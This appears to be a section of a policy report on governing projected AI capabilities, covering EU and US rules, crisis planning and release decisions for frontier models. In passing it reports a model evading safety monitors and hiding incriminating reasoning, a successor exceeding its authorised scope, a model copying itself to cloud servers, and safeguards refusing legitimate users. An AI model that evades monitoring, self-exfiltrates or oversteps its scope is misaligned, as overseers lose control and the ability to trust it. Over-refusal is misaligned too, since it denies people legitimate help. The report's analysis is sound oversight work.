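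The company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. For example, if the next tier begins at a time horizon of 40 hours and the company's best model is at 10 hours, the horizon has to double twice. That would take about six months on METR's trend since 2024, eight months if the doubling time is four months, and 14 months on the trend since 2019. The company could report a range of 6 to 14 months, because the Code accepts ranges and probability distributions. It may also use surveys and forecasts made with other companies, but it must explain its assumptions.

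When the company compares a model with its tiers, it must include a safety margin that allows for improvements after the test, weak elicitation, and users getting around safeguards. The margin must also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been, so a company whose earlier tests missed an ability should leave a wider margin next time.

The Code lets a signatory continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the risks are acceptable. If the risks are acceptable now but will foreseeably become unacceptable soon, the signatory must add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding and, where necessary, withhold or withdraw it. A forecast alone can therefore trigger a duty to act, although each signatory defines "acceptable" for itself.

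Before putting a model on the market, signatories must also tell the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for such models, how they intend to develop it over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ in ability, and what new safeguards they plan for those models. They must explain the foreseeable conditions under which their case for going ahead would no longer hold. At least every 12 months, they must review their whole framework, taking into account the next 12 months of development. Twelve months is a long interval if the time horizon doubles every four months, since it would grow eightfold between reviews. However, the Code requires an earlier review if a company has reason to think its framework is becoming inadequate.

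These duties confirm that European rules apply to projected capabilities, but the Code sets no minimum margin, so companies choose their own. In the earlier example of a company that tests quarterly and needs six months to build safeguards, the warning level had to be about 21% of the danger level. If that company set it at 80%, it could still call its margin "appropriate", and the AI Office would have to argue otherwise. The Office would at least have the material to do so, because it receives the unredacted framework within five business days and a detailed justification of the margin before release.

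Signing the Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, and lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act, but it can argue that another method is adequate. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

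The people who led the drafting doubted that the AI Office was ready to enforce the rules. In their statement, which accompanies Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that nobody at the Office was responsible for following frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the Office. They asked for a foresight unit and for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could cross the Act's compute threshold within a few years. A regulator gets little benefit from collecting forecasts from every frontier developer if it has no staff to compare them.

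### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which followed the vetoed SB 1047, has applied since January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as trusting frontier developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. This approach came from the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. The law is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by producing evidence that later policies can use.

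SB 53, as the legislature passed it in September 2025, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover the risks of using models inside the company. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

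SB 53 applies to a company before anyone knows what its next model can do, but it does not set a level of ability at which the company must stop or require a forecast of when a model will reach one. It affects how companies handle projected capabilities mainly by making the if-then commitments in a large developer's own framework enforceable. A developer that fails to follow its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though it can change a commitment later if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

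This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A company risks a fine if it promises to pause at a precise test score and then carries on, but it risks very little if it only promises to "consider appropriate measures". A single maximum fine is also small, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any developer large enough to owe it, and probably much less than the cost of delaying a major model by even a week. Publicity and the risk of later lawsuits may influence companies more.

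SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), according to Singer and colleagues. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators in December 2025 gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. All three states' laws rely on plans that developers write themselves, which is a weakness because a plan may include little about the next model.

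Much still depends on how California applies SB 53. Singer and colleagues list several unsettled choices, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. To cover projected capabilities more directly, California could expect each framework to include a dated forecast, as the EU's Code does, and compare the forecasts with later results. Singer and colleagues also write that California will have to respond to recursive self-improvement, and they do not regard the law as final.

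### Federal decisions about individual models

The federal government has mostly dealt with models that already exist. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Government testers can use that time to investigate an ability the developer could not rule out, but 30 days is too short to build most safeguards. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary.

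The administration also restricted access to some models case by case, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT‑5.6. Critics objected that these decisions followed no published standard. Without such a standard, a company cannot prepare its safeguards early because it does not know what officials will ask for. Outsiders also cannot tell whether two companies with similar models received similar treatment.

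One advantage of case-by-case decisions is that officials can respond to an ability nobody thought to include in a rule. Officials could keep much of that flexibility and still publish the kinds of evidence they consider, the safeguards they usually expect and the time they need to decide. Developers could then plan around a decision even if they could not predict the outcome. Several November 2026 proposals for new laws would replace such decisions with general rules.

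### Working out what a government must be able to do

A law that requires companies to report AI incidents is useful only if the officials who receive the reports can act on them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that current laws assume a government can trace the cause of an incident, contain it and repair the damage, but do not specify who would do this or how. Suppose an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers. Someone would have to notice, and an agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to make the cloud company shut the servers down. A government can check today whether it could do all of this, without estimating how likely such an escape is.

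Most governments rank risks by probability and impact, then prepare for the worst of them. This can fail even when they choose the right kind of disaster. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not account for a virus that people could spread without symptoms, such as Covid-19. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or seem extremely unlikely, which would exclude many projected AI capabilities.

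In capability-based planning, a method from defence and homeland security, planners start with a wide range of possible crises and work out what a government would need to be able to do in each. Mengesha and colleagues call these abilities "capabilities", but "functions" is clearer here because the crises also involve the capabilities of AI models.

The planners begin by building a library of scenarios covering four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they choose three features with two possible values each. In the biological class, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether the user is authorized to use the AI for that purpose, and whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread. This gives eight combinations per class, or 32 in all, and the finished library has just under 30 scenarios. If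 several scenarios fit one combination, the planners prefer the most severe.

This grid is meant to stop planners from filling the library with whatever worries them most. Twelve of the 15 national planning scenarios that the United States drew up in the 2000s involved terrorism, which skewed the list of functions officials derived from them. Someone still has to choose the grid's classes and features, so it does not remove bias, but it makes the choice visible.

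Next, the planners list 65 functions, each pairing an action with a target. For example, pairing "contain" with "deployment" means cutting off a model that is already in use. Taking one function and one scenario at a time, they go through the scenario in order to find the earliest moment when the crisis has created a need for the function, a well-meaning government would know that it should act, and the action can still reach its target. For that moment, they judge how much the function would help, whether anything could replace it, and how much damage it would do. Shutting down a large cloud provider might stop an escaped model, for example, but it would also cut off hospitals and businesses.

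Last, the planners judge whether a competent government could improvise the function. They look further along the scenario, to the last moment before delay would make the function less effective or more damaging. If a competent government with no special preparation could not have the function working by then, it has to be prepared in advance. In the example of the escaped model, officials might need a month to obtain the legal power to shut down servers. If the model could spread to other countries within a week, they would have to obtain that power beforehand.

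Once the ratings are finished, a government chooses a rule for deciding which functions matter most. Each rule counts the scenarios in which a function meets certain conditions.

| Rule | A function counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No-regret | the scenario needs it, it helps at least partly, and its side effects are not severe |
| Decisive-only | it would change the course of the crisis, and its side effects are not severe |
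| Do-no-harm | it helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it helps at least partly and nothing could replace it |
| Worst-case | it meets the load-bearing conditions and the scenario threatens human existence |

Officials who disagree about how much risk to accept can apply different rules to the same ratings. In a pilot, most rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising the right institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top of almost every list. The exception was the decisive-only rule. Mobilising institutions met its conditions in only 4% of scenarios (about one), while cutting off a deployed model met them in 32% (about nine). This is plausible, since coordination helps in almost any crisis but seldom ends one by itself.

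### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 functions and judged that a government could not rely on improvisation for 12 of them. In scenarios where people lose control of AI, 62% of the pairs of function and scenario involved something that the government would need but could not put together in time, compared with 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Much of the difference is probably because public health and cybersecurity agencies already have staff and procedures that they could redirect.

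Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 functions at once, with no substitute for any. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the functions may in effect have none. For example, if each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, and their failures were independent, all 12 would work only 28% of the time (0.9^12). At 95% each, all 12 would work 54% of the time. Perfecting one function would therefore help little if several others remained weak.

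These numbers illustrate the method and are not yet a good basis for a budget. A small research team supplied the ratings, and no function received more than two. Most of these functions have never been used in an AI crisis, so the team had to guess how well they would work. If the 13 functions are unusually difficult, a government might be able to improvise a much larger share of all 65. A full assessment would need many more experts to rate about 1,800 pairs of function and scenario, with up to five ratings per pair. Language models could do some of the rating, but researchers would first have to check their ratings against those of human experts.

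The method leaves out probabilities and counts every scenario equally, so the choice of scenarios affects the ranking much as a forecast would. If half of them involved an AI escaping human control, the ranking would favour functions that deal with escapes, however unlikely those were. Officials could weight the scenarios by likelihood, but that would bring back the predictions the method was meant to avoid. A reasonable compromise might be to run the ranking several times with different weights and put most trust in the functions that stay near the top.

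The pilot's most useful advice depends little on its exact numbers. The pilot recommends that a government choose a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance and check which working relationships it already has with AI companies, cloud providers and allies. Mengesha and colleagues cite Chatham House's finding that governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19, when the networks needed to be in place already. A government can take both steps without spending much money or believing that a particular ability is coming soon, and they would also help in a crisis unrelated to AI.

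### Deciding when to act

Capability-based planning identifies what a government needs but not when to acquire it. The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues recommends different timing for different kinds of policy. Security measures should respond to capabilities that models have demonstrated, without waiting for wide deployment, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Support for research, talent and computing infrastructure should continue regardless of forecasts, since it takes years to produce results and is expensive to stop and restart. Policies on jobs and wages can respond to changes that economists observe in the labour market.

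This advice concerns when to apply a measure, but preparation has to begin before the ability is demonstrated. A government can respond to a demonstrated ability only if it already has access to frontier models and people who can test them. Unemployment insurance and retraining programmes also need years of legislative and administrative work before a wave of job losses. For security, Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend planning for the shorter of the plausible timelines. If the ability arrives late, the government will have built a testing team sooner than it had to, at a fairly low cost.

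Sarma and colleagues also want officials to say in advance what would make them revise their plans, such as an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks without help, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. These developments should prompt a reassessment, but Sarma and colleagues advise against having them automatically trigger a particular response. Models have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that were expected to last for years, yet no single milestone has changed policy very much. People dispute what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate.

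Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, takes the opposite view for public bodies that use AI themselves. Xavier proposes that stricter access controls, independent review, closer human oversight or suspension take effect automatically if certain abilities or patterns of incidents appear. The framework has not been tested, but automatic rules seem well suited to these bodies. A court or tax office can suspend its own use of a model and resume it a week later, so a false alarm does limited damage. Officials considering a national restriction on a model need more room for judgement, because a mistake would affect many more people.

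A law could take a middle course between an automatic restriction and a promise to reconsider by automatically starting a process with a deadline. If a model reached a given level, the regulator would have to publish a decision within, say, 30 days, and the developer would have to keep interim safeguards in place until then. Officials would have to respond to the milestone but would keep their discretion over the outcome.

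Forecasts would also be more useful to officials if they were conditional on the choices officials face. Sarma and colleagues note that officials cannot tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would change it. A government would do better to ask how likely a damaging attack on water utilities is within two years if it pays for security upgrades now, and how likely it is if it waits. The difference between the two probabilities is the expected effect of paying for the upgrades now.

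### The time before an ability spreads

When a dangerous ability first appears in a model, usually only one company has it. Other developers need time to match it, and eventually the ability is likely to appear in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, calls the time before the ability spreads an *adaptation buffer*. She assumes that governments cannot permanently stop the spread, so she proposes that society use the buffer to strengthen its defences. Software companies could repair the flaws that the first model finds, for example, before attackers have a similar model.

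In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models trail closed ones by about four months. Four months is enough to fix many software flaws but not to replace the control systems of a country's water utilities. If the utilities need 12 months and start when the first model demonstrates the ability to attack these systems, attackers could have an open model with the same ability eight months before the utilities finish.

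A forecast adds to the time available:

preparation time = notice from the forecast + time until the ability spreads

OpenAI made its forecast in December 2025, about eight months before it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. With a four-month lag, defenders who started work in response to the forecast would have had about 12 months, just enough for the utilities in the example. Those who waited for the August announcement would have had four months. The government's early access adds at most 30 days of testing to this, and only if the developer would otherwise have shared the model sooner.

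The four-month figure is an estimate for models in general, so a particular skill may spread faster or more slowly. Some dangerous skills may depend on private data or expensive tools that developers of open models lack. The buffer can also disappear if someone steals the model's weights. But defenders may gain time if a company first gives access only to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

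The EU's Code already accounts for the open-model lag in one respect. Under the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, a company must protect its models' weights from theft, and its security goal must reflect the models' expected abilities as well as their current ones. But this duty does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. If open models stay about four months behind, security matters most in a model's first few months, and the company must have it in place before training finishes.

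A government can use the same arithmetic to decide when to start its own work. If a defence takes four months to build, the government can wait for the first demonstration, provided that officials notice it at once and the weights stay secure. Work on a defence that takes a year has to start about eight months before the demonstration, while the ability is still a forecast.

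## Should a dangerous capability that cannot be ruled out block deployment?

A dangerous capability that testers cannot rule out is usually a good reason to add protections before releasing a model, but only occasionally a reason to withhold it from everyone. Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof, which determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A developer could either wait to restrict a model until someone shows that it has the capability, or restrict it from the start until someone rules the capability out.

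The rules "restrict once shown" and "restrict until ruled out" lead to different decisions only when a model scores too high on a test for testers to dismiss the danger but too low to prove it. Suppose a developer decides beforehand that a score below 40 rules an ability out and a score above 80 demonstrates it. A model that scores 60 needs extra protection under the second rule but not the first. If a sharper test narrowed the inconclusive range to between 50 and 55, the choice of rule would matter for far fewer models.

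"Restrict" can also mean many things. A developer can train the model to refuse some requests, block dangerous answers, give the full abilities only to approved users, or leave a function out of the public version. These measures usually require a much smaller sacrifice than withholding the model, so by the expected-harm reasoning used earlier, they are worth taking at a lower probability of danger. A developer could reasonably block certain answers on a suspicion and still want a demonstration of the dangerous capability before refusing to release a model. Most of the well-known decisions roughly fit that pattern, though the earliest did not.

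### Precautions before proof

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT‑2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI knew the full model could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, and suspected people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two young researchers had published their own version of the full-size model.

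The uneventful outcome does not prove the caution was mistaken, because a staged release is meant to reveal problems while only weaker versions are available. But OpenAI had no threshold for the ability it feared, so outsiders could not tell which findings would end or extend the delay.

Anthropic had a much more explicit rule when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger protections for a model that reached a capability threshold and, as Anthropic explained, for one it had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below the threshold. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It began preparing them anyway because it thought the next models might need them, according to Anthropic's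 *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). When Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic still did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it released it with ASL-3 protections in place.

For most users, the main change was a set of classifiers, programs that check requests and answers and block a narrow class of dangerous ones. Anthropic exempted some users from the blocking. It also applied more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, including a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Such a limit slows a thief down because the weights are large. Copying one terabyte at one megabyte per second, for example, would take more than 11 days.

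To release Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, Anthropic still had to rule out the need for the next level of protection. That meant ruling out a more dangerous level of ability, which the model was further from reaching and for which tests could be more conclusive. A precautionary release of this kind always requires the developer to treat one threshold as reached and to judge that a higher one has not been.

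A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The protections are the same, but Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust them if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Opus 4 became Karnofsky's example of the "grey zone". More than nine months later, it was still unclear whether the model had reached the threshold, which shows that a provisional precaution can last a long time if nobody can complete the test that would end it.

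OpenAI made similar decisions twice. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user, and treated it as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had already set out in June the extra safeguards, testing and security it was adding as its models approached that level. In February 2026 it released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a coding model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

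Later events supported the cyber precaution fairly well. OpenAI later assessed GPT‑5.6 Sol as High, having strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February. This does not prove that GPT‑5.3‑Codex was High, but the safeguards soon became necessary, and by then OpenAI had been running them for months on a model that may not have required them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had much better evidence of danger when it decided how to release Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable, so the company reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use on 24 February. In later tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, announced that the company would not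 make the model generally available.

One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that instead of releasing the model, the company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and limited that use to cybersecurity.

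Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview was the strictest release decision of the period, but it was apparently voluntary. Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this.

Nobody yet knew how Claude Mythos Preview would do against a well-defended target. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave some of the best independent evidence in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Testers placed the model on a simulated company network and told it to take over the whole network, a 32-step task that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the task in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

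Three successes in ten attempts demonstrate the ability, but the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval). An attacker does not need a high rate, because even at 30%, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5). Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost $2,500 to $12,500 at the prices Anthropic set for partners, depending on the mix of input and output and before any discounts.

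The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access to the network, but that it could not say for sure whether the model could also attack well-defended ones, which would be a more dangerous ability.

The model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. A month later, a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and the company network simulation in 6 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the newer version as the one that partners had been using since 7 April. Anyone who had relied on the first result to rule out attacks on industrial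 systems would have been wrong about a model already in use.

Anthropic still had to judge which other dangers it could rule out. It relied on its safeguards to keep the risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapons very low. It thought the risk from novel ones would remain low even with a general release, but it was substantially uncertain. It also judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, which it defined as compressing two years of progress into one. The model's gains were above the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than AI doing the research. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and by November it had reported meeting a revised version of the threshold.

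Anthropic gradually widened access to the cyber abilities. By June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release of such abilities. A week later it launched Mythos 5 and, for general use, Fable 5.

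The speed of this change is surprising, but the two releases differed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later 5.1 versions explains that the company releases models of this class in two forms with different safeguards, and that the Fable form blocks certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic had said the hard part was making cyber safeguards both strong and precise. A public version that refuses more tasks needs less precise safeguards, but users with good reasons to ask are also refused. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access with less blocking.

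### GPT‑6 Astra

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing, on 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. At the time of the announcement, it paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training and evaluation.

The later tests were harder and more convincing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. This result and the expert trials against a browser and an operating system led OpenAI to rate the model Critical on 1 September.

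OpenAI released Astra two days later. The company at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Outsiders had very little time to examine the Critical finding before the release, although OpenAI had promised in August to let government agencies and some safety organisations test the model.

Once a developer accepts that a model has a dangerous ability, it must show that its safeguards are adequate. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusals alone would not be enough. If attempts were independent and each had an 8.5% chance of working, someone who made eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, though real attempts are neither independent nor equally good. OpenAI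 therefore also uses classifiers, applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky, and checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI disclosed a weakness in that monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests designed to provoke evasion, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol did. If Astra is both better behaved and harder to monitor, its release depends more on its good behaviour and less on monitoring. OpenAI later shelved the release of a successor, GPT‑6.1 Astra, that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

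### What each burden would have required

The seven decisions can be compared with what "restrict once shown" would have required.

| Decision | Evidence of the dangerous ability | Under "restrict once shown" | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑2, 2019 | Suspected, with no threshold | Full release | Withheld the full model for nine months |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Not ruled out | Release with ordinary protections | Released it with ASL-3 |
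| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Not ruled out | Release with ordinary protections | Released it with High safeguards |
| GPT‑5.3‑Codex, February 2026 | Not ruled out | Release with ordinary protections | Released it with High safeguards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Demonstrated | Restriction | Gave access only to selected defenders |
| Astra, August 2026 | Not ruled out | No pause | Paused some internal work |
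| Astra, September 2026 | Demonstrated | Restriction | Released it with the strongest cyber functions limited to testers |

In five of the seven cases, the developer did more than "restrict once shown" would have required. These cases are well known because of the precautions, so they do not show that companies are generally cautious. A model that a company wrongly clears attracts no attention at the time. The virology forecast described earlier is a warning, since most of the experts had apparently missed an ability in a model already on the market.

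The evidence of dangerous capabilities was also broadly similar for Mythos Preview and the September version of Astra, but Anthropic withheld its model from general release and OpenAI released its model. The main difference was that Anthropic did not think in April that its safeguards were adequate for a general release, whereas OpenAI judged in September that its own were. A demonstrated capability means a developer has to act, but the choice between withholding a model and releasing it with protections depends mostly on whether the protections work.

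### The cost to users and defenders

Precautions burden people who have done nothing wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate tasks, including long-running work unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

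Defenders lose more when a developer withholds the model entirely. After the June expansion, Glasswing had about 200 members, while Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need access to the best tools. Even if the total is only 200,000, the programme had reached about one in a thousand. Its members are much more important than average, since Anthropic estimated that for most of the new ones, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. A small hospital benefits when its software supplier fixes a flaw, but this doesn't help with flaws in software the hospital built itself.

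How much the others lost depends on which of the model's skills were new. An attacker has to find a flaw and then develop an *exploit*, a working way to use it. Epoch AI found a clear jump in exploit development but much weaker evidence of a jump in finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that people had already scanned with AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

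If that is right, the restriction was better targeted than it first appears. Defenders outside the programme could still search for flaws with public models, while attackers had no access to the best tool for exploiting them. However, working exploits also help defenders confirm that a flaw is real and decide which flaws to fix first.

More access would not have increased security proportionally either. By June, Anthropic considered the bottleneck to be verifying, disclosing and fixing flaws rather than finding them. An organisation with more reports than it can handle gains little from a model that produces more, but it would benefit from help with repairs. This is a reason to pair restricted access with money and staff for the software's maintainers.

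### Danger as publicity

Calling a model too dangerous to release can make it sound impressive. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit thread on whether Mythos Preview was hype or marketing, where commenters brought up GPT‑2. InfoQ also reports a suspicion that the model might be extremely expensive and not good enough at other work, in which case safety would be a convenient reason not to sell it.

A company has an incentive to exaggerate, so outsiders should weigh its claims by how well others can check them. AISI tested Mythos Preview and confirmed a real advance, within the limits of its simulations. Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI concluded that the abilities "aren't just 'hype'". The developer Simon Willison, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*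 (2026), also thought the restriction sounded necessary.

The behaviour of companies and governments is weaker evidence. Ball notes in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined the effort, and that the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary called bank leaders to an urgent meeting. But free early access to a powerful tool is attractive even to a company that doubts the danger, and officials may hold a meeting as a precaution.

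The publicity objection is more persuasive against a company that announces a danger and gives outsiders no way to test it. In 2019 OpenAI published too little for others to measure the harm it feared from GPT‑2. A developer that withholds a model for safety reasons could answer most of this objection by giving independent testers the version it uses and letting them publish the results, including unflattering ones.

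### When nothing can be ruled out

A developer can rule out a capability only with a test that a model lacking that capability would fail. Tests are becoming too easy for this. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the benchmark could not distinguish it from an even better model. AISI warned in April that simulations without defenders would soon be unable to tell the strongest models apart. Nearly saturated benchmarks had already misled people about Mythos Preview, because GPT‑5.5 scored about as well on several of them despite being much weaker at developing exploits, according to Epoch AI.

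If this continues, "restrict until ruled out" could become a permanent restriction on every new model. The label would then carry little information, and companies might stop taking it seriously. Anthropic has partly avoided this problem. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, describes the company's new policy as putting less weight on ruling thresholds in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. This approach avoids demanding an impossible proof, but it gives outsiders fewer fixed criteria for checking the company.

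Harder tests help for a while, because a model that has mastered the old tests could still fail the new ones. AISI, for example, planned simulations with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Harder tests cannot prove that an ability is absent, but a policy of "restrict until ruled out" does not require proof of zero risk. Under Anthropic's rule, the standard was whether a model was *sufficiently far* below a threshold, and a model that cannot complete much easier tasks can meet it.

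When a developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability, it makes more sense to assume the model has it and test the safeguards. The developer then has to show that determined attackers fail to get dangerous help from the model. This is also a claim about absence, but the developer can strengthen it by fixing each failure it finds. It has no similar way to strengthen a claim that the model lacks an ability it already has. The precaution should also have a review date. Otherwise users may put up with its drawbacks for years after everyone has stopped trying to find out whether the model has the capability.

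### Rivals and preparation

One company's restriction is of limited use if another company releases an equally dangerous model. This problem already arose with GPT‑2 in 2019. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and thought they might release them without safeguards. Only three months later, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical. No common test shows whether Astra and Mythos are equally capable, but both companies report that their models found and exploited unknown flaws in well-protected software without help.

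However, OpenAI, like Anthropic, separated the most dangerous cyber functions from its public model, so a rival's arrival did not end all restraint in this case. Other developers may not do the same, and one that publishes its model's weights cannot withhold a function in the same way, because users can remove the controls. If an open-weight model matched Mythos, restricting Mythos would no longer protect anyone and would only handicap defenders. Until then, the benefit of the delay depends largely on how much defenders accomplish during it.

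GPT‑5.5's public release without a cyber catastrophe is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, though some people cite it to argue that the fears were exaggerated. Epoch AI puts GPT‑5.5 two to three months ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about seven, and attackers may need time to learn to use a new tool.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was not especially surprised by Mythos. He wrote that it was "right about on trend for a model of its size" and training compute, and that people had forecast expert-level hacking for years. Epoch AI found that the model was seven months early, but it plotted ability against release date, while Ball compared the model with what its scale would predict. The two assessments are compatible because a model much larger than usual can be on trend for its scale and well ahead of the trend for its release date.

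Anthropic could have had more warning than anyone else because it knew how large the model was before training finished. Utilities and software maintainers who relied only on the trend over time had reason to expect such abilities around November, not April. Telling governments and critical suppliers about an unusually large training run in advance, in confidence if necessary, could have given them some of those seven months to prepare.

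Ball concludes from the episode that AI companies should not be left alone, but he opposes nationalising them or requiring licences for their models. He favours a national transparency standard, more government testing, and private organisations that verify companies' safety claims. These measures would help with the burden of proof because someone other than the developer would check whether an ability is present and whether the safeguards work, but they would not supply the safeguards. People had forecast expert-level hacking for years, yet in June 2026 Anthropic knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough to release a model with that ability to everyone.

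## Can a deployment rely on an ability expected only at larger scale?

An organisation can reasonably prepare for an ability it expects the next model to have, but it should not use today's model as though the ability were already there. If a deployment relies on a capability, such as accuracy or a safety property, the organisation should treat it as absent until someone has shown it in the conditions of use.

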